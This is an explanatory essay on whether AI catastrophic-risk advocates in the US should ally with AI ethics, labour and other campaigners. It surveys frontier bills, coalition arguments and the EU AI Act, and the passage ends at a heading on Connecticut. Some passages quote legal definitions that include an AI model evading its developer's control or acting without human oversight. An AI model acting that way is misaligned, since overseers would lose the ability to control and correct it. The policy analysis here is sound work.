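# Do Broad Coalitions Dilute Catastrophic-Risk Priorities? The Worry Among AI Safety Advocates

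## What are frontier bills, and which two camps might join forces?

AI safety advocates work to reduce catastrophic risk, which is the risk that an AI system causes mass death or very large damage, for example through weapons, a cyberattack or loss of human control. In the United States, they disagree about whether to join forces with campaigners on other AI issues, such as discrimination, harmful content, job losses and the building of data centres. Opponents of a broad alliance fear that it would use up their political capital (their limited money, staff time, credibility and attention from legislators) on other people's demands. They also fear partisan coding, in which the public and politicians come to see an issue as belonging to one party. Supporters think the groups are too weak to beat the technology industry separately. Much of the argument is about what belongs in a bill.

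### What a frontier-only bill requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A frontier-only bill imposes duties related to catastrophic risk on the companies that develop such models. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025. Laws in New York and Illinois and two proposals in Congress have much the same structure.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The plan covers how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company, rather than the state, sets the danger thresholds. The law constrains the company by requiring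 it to follow its published plan and barring it from making misleading statements about the plan. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. California counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if death or injury follows, while a draft bill that appeared in the House of Representatives in June 2026 counts the theft alone.

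SB 53 does not require an outside audit; the safety plan need only describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state and federal texts, explains that Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers. The last usual element is whistleblower protection, which bars companies from punishing staff who report violations. Under the June draft, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

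That draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment. Its definition of catastrophic risk is fairly typical. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also come about in one of these ways:

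- the model gives help that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or its user.

A hiring system that rejects Black applicants falls outside this definition, and so does a deepfake of a schoolgirl. State laws require the harm to arise from a "single incident", but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the House draft does not. Read literally, the draft could therefore cover some harms that consumer groups also care about, such as many small frauds that a model carried out without supervision until the losses passed $1 billion.

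Legislators use computing power and revenue to decide which companies a frontier bill covers. A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Compute is a crude measure of capability, but a company can estimate it before training begins, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider that advantage when it reviews the threshold each year. The revenue test spares universities and small firms the heaviest duties, which SB 53 and the House draft both reserve for developers that take in more than $500 million a year. California's legislators conceded in the statute that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

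In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan moved the catastrophic-risk rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and changed the second test. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a "large" tier for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" tier begins at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. A young laboratory that spends heavily but has relatively little revenue could therefore be "large" under the FRONTIER Act but not in California.

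Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Under "floor preemption," it overrides only the weaker ones. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, whereas Trahan proposed floor preemption for the FRONTIER Act on November 19, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

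### The two camps and their quarrel

Most of the original support for frontier-only bills came from the AI safety camp, which has quarrelled with a second camp, usually called AI ethics. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two differ mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and on how to stop such a system from pursuing goals that clash with human values. Ethicists concentrate on problems with today's technology, such as bias, deepfakes and misinformation, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy that models consume. Policy aimed at these present-day harms, as well as at job loss and harm to children, can be called a harm-focused agenda. Writers used to label the two camps' concerns "long-term" and "near-term", but Häggström wants to drop those labels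 because many experts now expect the dangerous breakthrough within years.

The camps also differ politically. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, observe that ethicists stress labour, racial and environmental harms, which are familiar concerns of the left, while many in the safety camp have more in common with techno-libertarians or national security hawks.

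The quarrel became very public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. A one-sentence letter in May placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström recounts the surge of complaints that followed. An editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Some critics suspected technology companies of raising the alarm to draw attention away from their existing products.

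The dispute was partly about attention, which the critics assumed was fixed, and partly about whether the risk was real. Meredith Whittaker, one of the ethicists Häggström discusses, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money and attention spent on it are wasted, but if she is wrong, demanding that safety researchers keep quiet is itself dangerous. Goodwill between the camps can't settle that question, but they can still agree on many policies.

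Accounts differ on how mutual the hostility was. Arnold and Toner write that many people on the safety side play down existing harms as trivial beside the cataclysm they fear. Häggström expected the hostility to be mutual but found that it was not. He reports that the calls for the other side to leave the limelight came overwhelmingly from ethicists, and that the safety people he talks to hardly ever object to the ethicists' actual work. He places himself on the safety side and relies partly on conversations with his own colleagues, so his finding needs some discounting. Still, it is fairly clear that ethicists in 2023 feared talk of catastrophe would crowd out their subject. The safety advocates who now warn against broad alliances fear that other issues will crowd out catastrophic risk.

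The two camps agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Arnold and Toner list policies that each could support for its own reasons: more technical expertise in government, better methods for measuring what AI systems can do, independent audits, public tracking of incidents, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes damage. Audits and incident reports are already the core of most frontier bills. But the camps could agree to require audits and still disagree about what auditors should check. An auditor who checks only for bioweapons risk does nothing for someone denied a loan by an algorithm.

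Other groups have since become involved. Unions and worker advocates press for protection against job losses, and Connecticut now requires employers who announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether AI played a part. Child-safety campaigners have a stake in some frontier bills. A Utah proposal by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required the largest developers to publish a catastrophe plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child-protection plan (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Opponents of data centres became influential in the midterm elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many of those voters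 were thinking of catastrophe rather than their electricity bills.

Populists of both parties are the remaining newcomers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Democrats and some MAGA Republicans opposed President Trump's December 2025 order that federal agencies withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found grassroots activists on the left and the right who wanted far-reaching state rules, and quoted Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas congressman, calling preemption a "non-starter".

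### How "AI safety" came to mean more than catastrophe

The name of the safety camp has itself become confusing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a November 2022 talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous. Häggström tells the story as a joke about two tribes that despise each other, but it also shows that even a well-informed outsider could not tell the camps apart by their names. Arnold and Toner distinguish the camps carefully but still use "AI safety advocates of all stripes" to mean both.

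Chatbots probably did much to broaden the term's meaning. A company that sells a chatbot uses much the same methods to train it to refuse requests for racist jokes and to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions, so it naturally calls both safety. Häggström notes that the continuity between the two fields has become especially noticeable in work on large language models. Government offices also combine the subjects. The June draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, develop tools to watermark synthetic images and examine safeguards against AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons.

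Some people in the safety camp responded with a deliberately clumsy substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", meaning the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Its first use is uncertain, but it spread through social media and blogs in the early 2020s with help from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI catastrophe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It never reached legislation, which uses the more sober term "catastrophic risk". Its proponents worried that a politician who associates "safety" with offensive jokes might vote against rules on bioweapons, and some advocates later warned that conservatives would hear "woke AI".

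### Broad coalitions, broad bills and stringent bills

"Broad" and "narrow" can describe either coalitions or bills. A coalition is broad if its members care about many different things, and a bill is broad if it covers many subjects. A broad package is a single bill or order that combines catastrophic-risk rules with harm-focused or other measures. A bill's stringency is separate from its breadth and refers to how much the bill requires on each subject it covers.

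Official documents blur the distinction between a bill's scope and its stringency. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", but both bills dealt with the same subject, and SB 53 mainly required less. Amendments listed by the California Legislature weakened its requirements further, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

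Of the two federal texts, the June draft runs to 269 pages and covers teacher training, layoff notices and the liquid cooling of data centres, while the FRONTIER Act is limited to catastrophic risk.

| | Scope | Outside checks on the largest developers | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Almost wholly frontier risk | None required | $1 million per violation |
| June draft (2026) | Broad package | Licensed auditor every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
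| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Frontier risk only | Yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The emergency orders in the last row, which only the narrow federal bill contains, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The broad draft requires more of frontier developers than SB 53 does. A bill's scope alone is therefore a poor guide to how strict its frontier rules are.

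A broad coalition also need not produce a broad bill. The California Legislature names three organisations as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy, and two AI policy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill is still narrow, with only one item beyond frontier risk, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Groups can cooperate on a bill and keep separate agendas. If they merged, they would adopt a joint agenda, and each group would take on the others' demands as its own.

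## What exactly is the fear, and who holds it?

Safety advocates who distrust broad coalitions often say that catastrophic risk will get lost. This could happen in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

- Catastrophic-risk text shrinks in broad packages. Frontier provisions that share a bill with other subjects would lose more between introduction and passage than provisions that stand alone.
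- Political capital goes to other issues. Safety groups would spend staff time, money and credibility on their partners' demands, and legislators who had just voted on deepfakes would feel that they had dealt with AI.
- Allies veto useful deals. A safety group would turn down a compromise that reduced catastrophic risk because its partners couldn't accept some other part of it, such as preemption.
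- The issue acquires a partisan coding. Voters and legislators would divide by party over frontier rules, and the division would widen after safety groups joined forces with one side.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. A broad package could keep all of its frontier text but pass on a party-line vote, leaving it exposed to repeal when the other party took power. A safety group could spend its whole budget on frontier risk and still have a partner block its deal. The longest accounts of the fear also stress different parts of it.

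### A large coalition with one demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans. They argued for this in their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people had urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, so that the public would hear one simple anti-AI message. They respond in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the book's companion website.

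They object on political grounds and set aside the merits of each issue. They want the coalition to include people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They expect it to fall apart if everyone has to agree on a long list of loosely related questions before working together on superintelligence. They conclude that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity".

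This effect could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of voters would back a ban, and that each of three further demands drives away 40 percent of the remaining supporters. The coalition would shrink to 13 percent of voters. But this calculation assumes that people leave over any demand they reject, and that the extra demands attract nobody. In legislative coalitions, members often accept demands they don't share in order to get their own. Whether bundling demands shrinks or enlarges a coalition depends on whether more people compromise or leave over demands they reject.

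Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War to support their view. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, but treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat from ideological defeat. That let them set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation treaties while remaining enemies. The comparison suits an international ban, which rival governments would have to sign while disagreeing about nearly everything else. It is less helpful for a bill in Congress, where a sponsor can often win votes by adding provisions.

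They encourage people who care about other AI issues to work on them separately, and they will work with people whose politics they reject. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, at MIRI's offices, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Their demand, a ban on superintelligence, covers a single subject but is far more stringent than any of the frontier bills in Congress or the states.

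### How a movement could change hands

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, AI policy commentator Anton Leicht expects a popular campaign to broaden even if its founders don't intend it to. He published the essay in September 2025, about two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, and cited the book as a sign of the trend that worried him.

His argument begins with recruitment. Most people who want AI regulation did not come to that view through arguments about loss of control, which are complicated and have never caught on as a political platform. Organisers who wanted a crowd would therefore have to appeal to people's existing feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies, and the recruits would bring those priorities with them.

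A fixed demand might still keep such a crowd focused on catastrophic risk, but Leicht thinks organisers can't give it one, because the useful demand keeps changing. It depends on how competitive Chinese models are, how much computing power goes into training versus running a model, and which stage of training advances capability most. A pause at the level of GPT-4, he says, would be basically unworkable by now, as would rules that apply above roughly 10²⁵ training operations. (The frontier bills of 2025 and 2026 set the threshold ten times higher.) A small group of specialists can drop an outdated demand quickly, but in a mass movement a change of goal can feel like betrayal, and arguments about it often split the membership.

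The lack of visible progress makes such changes harder to justify. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and cite the death toll to show that they were still pursuing the same goal. AI safety advocates have no comparable way to show that the probability of extinction is falling. Leicht warns that some apparent victories may even do harm, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally.

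Leaders without a stable demand or a visible measure of success will struggle to keep members focused on the original purpose. Hostility to big technology companies, or worry about discrimination or the environment, is easier to explain and act on. Leicht expects such causes to take over and turn the movement into an "everything bagel" of populist commitments.

These steps are plausible, but Leicht's main historical example supports only some of them. The Brexit campaign united people who had many different reasons for wanting to leave the European Union. He notes that after it won, nobody managed to rally the same people around another issue, and the anti-EU party UKIP did badly in the following years. This supports his view that movements adapt poorly, but it also shows that a very mixed coalition can stick to one demand until it wins, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

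Leicht also gives a reason catastrophic-risk text might shrink even if every ally acted in good faith. A movement influences politicians by offering them votes in return for a policy. If its members joined for reasons that have little to do with that policy, the offer isn't very believable, and a politician can please them with something else. Many laws would satisfy people who want "AI regulation" without making a catastrophe less likely.

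The other half of his essay concerns credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they believed the public opposition, voiced by populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, was genuine, and voted as they did for that reason. If safety funders had been organising the populist right beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed angry phone calls as manufactured. He also expects outsiders to judge careful policy organisations by the movement's worst moments, particularly if the same donors fund those organisations and the groups responsible for those moments.

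An attack in April 2026 shows that this last danger is real. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reports that the man police arrested had written online about existential risk from AI, roughly the risk of human extinction. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. PauseAI condemned the attack. If the allegations are true, the attacker was preoccupied with extinction, and keeping jobs and deepfakes off the agenda would not have prevented the embarrassment.

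### The astronomer and the zoning reform

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, is about the credibility of individual advocates. It describes an imaginary astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect the asteroid. She also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may well be correct, but people begin to wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention to spare, and they come to see it as a political cause rather than an emergency.

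The author accepts that safety advocates will be involved in politics, since they are asking governments to regulate some of the richest companies on Earth, but distinguishes "load-bearing" politics from "hobby" politics. Load-bearing politics is whatever the mission requires, such as licensing, treaties and control of computing power. Hobby politics is everything else, such as immigration, feminism, the Middle East and housing in San Francisco. Advocates lose some credibility with people who disagree each time they voice a hobby opinion, and the author thinks the whole movement loses credibility too.

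The essay also warns that AI safety could become identified with one party. Regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing, and the author believes the public is already starting to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. Drawing mainly on the history of climate politics, the author argues that opponents will deliberately push an issue towards one party and that a universal message won't protect it. The author proposes that safety organisations take no position on other subjects, that people in public-facing roles keep their pet causes to themselves, and that the movement seek champions in both parties.

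The essay's implications for other AI issues are less clear. Its examples of hobby politics have nothing to do with AI, whereas the disputed coalitions involve deepfakes, layoffs and data centres, which are closer to a safety group's work. By the essay's definition, backing a deepfake bill is a hobby because preventing extinction does not require it, but it becomes load-bearing if it wins votes for rules on frontier AI. We therefore need to know whether an alliance brings votes before we can classify it.

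One reader doubted the analogy and offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample. Stallman posts about many subjects, some of them trivial, yet this reader still finds it clear that he regards climate change as an existential threat. Perhaps he has done what he can about the climate and is spending his remaining time on other things. Another participant replied that each unrelated opinion still pushes away some people who don't share it and does nothing for the main cause. Both writers rely on their impressions of a famous activist. An experiment could test the point by showing people the same warning from advocates who comment on other issues and from advocates who don't.

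### When allies mean different things by one word

The term "conflationary alliance" now often comes up in this debate. It comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who uses it in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) for an alliance whose members agree that something is important because they use one word for several different things.

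His example concerns consciousness rather than legislation. Between 2008 and 2018 Critch informally asked dozens of people, most of them academics, what they meant by "consciousness", in conversations that usually lasted one to three hours. He remembers about thirty of the conversations and sorts the answers into 17 meanings, including introspection, pleasure and pain, being awake, and sensing where one's body is. More than 80 percent of people seemed surprised when he told them what others had said. Almost all of them considered consciousness valuable, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection without noticing that they disagreed about what consciousness is. The evidence is weak, because Critch took few notes and reported from memory. One reader who reviewed the post called the method misleading but thought the concept useful.

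An alliance of this kind grows because of confusion over what a word means, since each additional meaning brings in the people who care about it. Insisting on a definition may split the alliance into factions, so members tend to resist definitions, deliberately or out of habit, and alliances that resist them tend to last longer.

Critch mentions "safety" and "alignment" as other terms that people may be conflating, but he declines to argue about them there. The idea would apply to a crowd that demands "AI safety", which might include parents worried about chatbots, artists worried about copying and people worried about extinction. A legislature could pass a law on children's chatbots and truthfully announce that it had acted on AI safety. The people worried about extinction would then have to point out that they had meant something else, which would strain the alliance.

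In *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to a series of posts, Critch describes a continual tension between clarifying an alliance's shared concept and keeping everyone on the same team. Big-tent politics tends to produce conflationary alliances, he writes, "although not necessarily". He tries not to build one unless he is willing to acknowledge that its members mean different things by the concept and to take all the meanings seriously. An AI coalition could do much the same by publishing a list of what each member wants.

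### Where these writers disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares want to mobilise the public, while Leicht wants safety advocates to stop trying to do so. They disagree partly about whether the movement has a demand that can last. Leicht says it has nothing as ambitious as leaving the European Union, and that its actual demands, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are too dull to rally anyone. A ban on superintelligence would avoid some of the problems he describes, because it is ambitious enough and campaigners wouldn't need to rewrite the slogan every time training methods changed. But the details of enforcement would still need revision, and a ban is much harder to obtain than a transparency law. Leicht would not be reassured, since he fears a movement will promote unworkable proposals, and he treats the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an early example of its crude messaging.

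*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, also disagrees with Leicht. It accepts public campaigning but argues that safety organisations should have the discipline to keep quiet about everything else. Leicht would prefer several separate groups, each built around a particular AI issue. Under his plan, other issues are useful as long as nobody gathers them all into one movement.

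Critch's concept of a conflationary alliance helps explain why a large coalition need not be confused. Members of such an alliance agree on a word but may disagree about what to demand. Yudkowsky and Soares's coalition would share a specific demand, even if its members disagreed about almost everything else. Either kind of coalition can be large and varied, but one that can write down the law it wants is much less likely to find out after the vote that its members wanted different laws.

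### The case for needing allies

People who warn about dilution assume that catastrophic risk has a place on the political agenda that allies could take away. Alex McCoy and John Sherman think it barely has one. McCoy is Head of Left Coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, is president of the AI Risk Network and runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that explains existential risk to the public. Both spoke to Transformer for its article on broadening the movement.

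The article cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office against the race to build more powerful AI. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million.

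McCoy argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and political influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. Congress will legislate on AI sooner or later, he argues, and the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, their concerns "will be left out". McCoy and his opponents both fear that the law will omit catastrophic risk, but he expects this to happen if safety groups stay outside the coalition. He also thinks that people already affected by AI will fight hardest, so a movement needs their energy as well as their numbers.

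He disputes the charge that these are separate causes. Jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms", he says, of a problem that safety advocates are also trying to fix, which is that billionaire investors and executives answer to nobody and are gathering enormous power. If he is right, rules that restrain the companies would help with all of these problems, but the overlap is probably only partial. A company that treated its workers well and answered to an elected board could still lose control of a model, because controlling it is a technical problem as well as a political one.

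Sherman's main concern is existential risk, but he says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". A Transformer article illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a data centre is being built behind the local school. The teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and no one knows what they do there. The older child is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants safety advocates to approach people like these through the worries they already have, and he says advocates who refuse are stuck.

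The Seismic poll gives some support to both sides. An issue that the public ranks last is unlikely to draw large protests or decide an election, so McCoy and Sherman have reason to look for allies. But coalition members who share the public's ranking will be tempted to trade away the frontier rules first when negotiations get difficult. A low ranking also doesn't prove that catastrophic-risk bills can't pass on their own. Legislators pass many technical laws that hardly anyone would march for, and people who rank extinction last may still support a law to prevent it.

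An ally's commitment to rules on catastrophic risk depends largely on whether it accepts that AI is powerful. In the discussion below *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one participant argued that the left regards AI as a scam and so rejects the premise that it will transform the world. Another replied that many people on the left do fear catastrophe, and called the failure to ally with them one of the safety community's biggest missed opportunities. A partner that believes AI doesn't really work has little reason to protect rules meant for highly capable systems. It might vote for them as a favour, but it would lose nothing by dropping them. A union that expects AI to replace its members is a safer partner in this respect, because it already takes the technology seriously.

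Sherman's career gives Leicht's side some support. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired him as director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. Leicht admits that quiet work among experts also has drawbacks. He told Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between people who think of themselves as insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

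### How common is the worry?

The evidence about how many safety advocates share the fear is anecdotal. Transformer writes that the community has "historically worried" that attention to ordinary concerns would come at the expense of existential risk and might exclude it from legislation altogether. Joseph Miller, who was organising a PauseAI protest in Britain, had a different impression. He wrote in a February 2026 post in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that the vast majority of people in AI safety favour big-tent protests in theory, but have misgivings about actually working with groups that don't emphasise existential risk.

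When Miller posted the same message on LessWrong, a reader questioned it, saying that many people, including the reader, worried that conflationary alliances might backfire. Miller replied that he had only anecdotes, but that he had talked to quite a few people and most liked the idea of using other concerns about AI to add force to shared demands. Both accounts may be accurate, since each writer was presumably describing his or her own acquaintances, and someone can approve of a joint march without wanting a joint bill.

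Miller is enthusiastic about coalitions but still takes the fear seriously. He partnered on the protest with Pull the Plug, a new group that concentrates on the harms AI is causing now. He found its organisers sincere and good to work with, but he gave PauseAI UK a separate sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier development so that the public could tell the two groups apart.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected to such alliances, arguing that safety advocates still have to make people understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human. In this reader's view, audiences tend to slip back into picturing a better chatbot, and talk of present-day harms mostly distracts from the explanation. The reader would feel differently if advocates already had feasible policies that would greatly reduce the danger and needed only a big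 enough coalition to enact them. McCoy, by contrast, is thinking about how to win a vote in Congress, so some of the disagreement is about whether advocates should now focus on explaining the problem or on getting legislation passed.

### When is a diluted bill worth having?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to establish. Suppose that a safety group can back either a frontier-only bill or a broad package. The narrow bill passes with probability *p*. The broad one passes with probability *q* and, if it passes, keeps a share *r* of the narrow bill's frontier content. On average the narrow bill delivers *p* of the frontier content, and the broad one delivers *q* times *r*. The group should choose the broad bill when

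*q* × *r* > *p*, or equivalently *r* > *p*/*q*.

Suppose, for illustration only, that the narrow bill has a 0.20 chance of passing (*p*) and the broad bill has a 0.35 chance (*q*). If the broad bill keeps half the frontier content, its expected value is 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, which is below the narrow bill's 0.20. If it keeps 70 percent, its expected value is 0.245, and the broad bill is better. The break-even share is 0.20/0.35, or about 57 percent, so the group could let its allies bargain away up to about 43 percent of the frontier content before the narrow bill became the better choice.

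Different beliefs about the politics lead to very different break-even shares.

| Illustrative belief | *p* | *q* | Share the broad bill must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies help, and the narrow bill has a fair chance | 0.20 | 0.35 | 57% |
| The narrow bill is nearly hopeless without allies | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Extra demands drive supporters away | 0.20 | 0.15 | 133% |

McCoy's argument resembles the second row, where even a badly weakened bill is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument resembles the last row, where the broad bill is less likely to pass than the narrow one, so even keeping all the frontier content would not be enough.

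Anyone who judges a bill by its introduced text can easily overestimate *r*. Suppose the broad bill has a 5 percent chance of passing intact and a 30 percent chance of passing with only 40 percent of its frontier content. Its total chance of passing is still 35 percent, but on average it delivers 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.17, which is less than the narrow bill's 0.20. Someone who read only the introduced text would have put the broad bill at 0.35.

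The formula also counts half of the frontier content as worth half as much, which may be wrong. A duty to report incidents could be useful without an audit, but a ban on superintelligence that exempted half the companies might be worth almost nothing. *r* could also be 1 or higher, because allies could strengthen the frontier rules. The broad House draft of June 2026 required more of frontier developers than California's narrow law. A preemption clause could have the opposite effect by cancelling state rules already in force. The formula also leaves out the value of the rest of the package, which matters to anyone who cares about discrimination or job losses for their own sake.

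The largest omission is probably the effect on later bills. With *r* at 0.7, the broad bill's advantage is 0.245 − 0.20 = 0.045. If the campaign for it made the issue seem partisan and cut the chance of a later, full-strength frontier bill by 5 percentage points, the loss of 0.05 would exceed that advantage. If the campaign instead won allies who raised the later bill's chance by 5 points, the advantage would grow to 0.095.

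## What happens to catastrophic-risk rules inside broad packages?

Frontier rules in a broad package can lose some of their text, be delayed while legislators argue about other subjects, or fail with the rest of the bill. People who fear dilution tend to treat these outcomes as the same, although a weakened law still imposes some obligations, unlike a failed bill. The European Union, Connecticut, Britain and Canada have all addressed powerful models alongside other AI issues, or planned to, with quite different results.

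### How frontier rules entered Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's original April 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained no rules for frontier models. It followed the pattern of EU product safety law, in which a maker's duties depend on what the product is for. A system that sorted job applications or scored borrowers would count as high-risk, and its maker would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The scheme had no obvious category for a model with thousands of possible uses.

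National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their joint position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, asking that developers of what it called foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and involve independent experts in that work.

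France, Germany and Italy then came close to removing the binding duties, proposing in November 2023 that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and did not want to hold them back. The compromise reached in December 2023 kept binding rules but limited the risk duties to the most capable models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

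Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, brought the two closer by requiring signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

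The AI Act had no frontier rules when it was proposed in 2021. They were added later, although the final version requires less of most developers than Parliament wanted. Governments protecting their own companies pushed to weaken the rules, and they would presumably have done the same to a separate frontier law. It's also doubtful that a separate law would have existed. No EU institution was proposing one in 2021, and the AI Act was already halfway through the legislative process by the time ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

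Since then the frontier rules have kept to their timetable better than the rest of the Act. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

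The postponement counts against the view that a broad package always sacrifices its catastrophic-risk rules first. But Europe had practical reasons to treat the two parts differently. The high-risk duties apply to a very large number of companies and depend on national authorities and on technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished, while the model duties apply to a handful of developers and have one main enforcer. A separate bill could give frontier rules the same advantages, so the timetable shows that packaging did no obvious harm, but not that it helped.

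### What Connecticut kept in its frontier section

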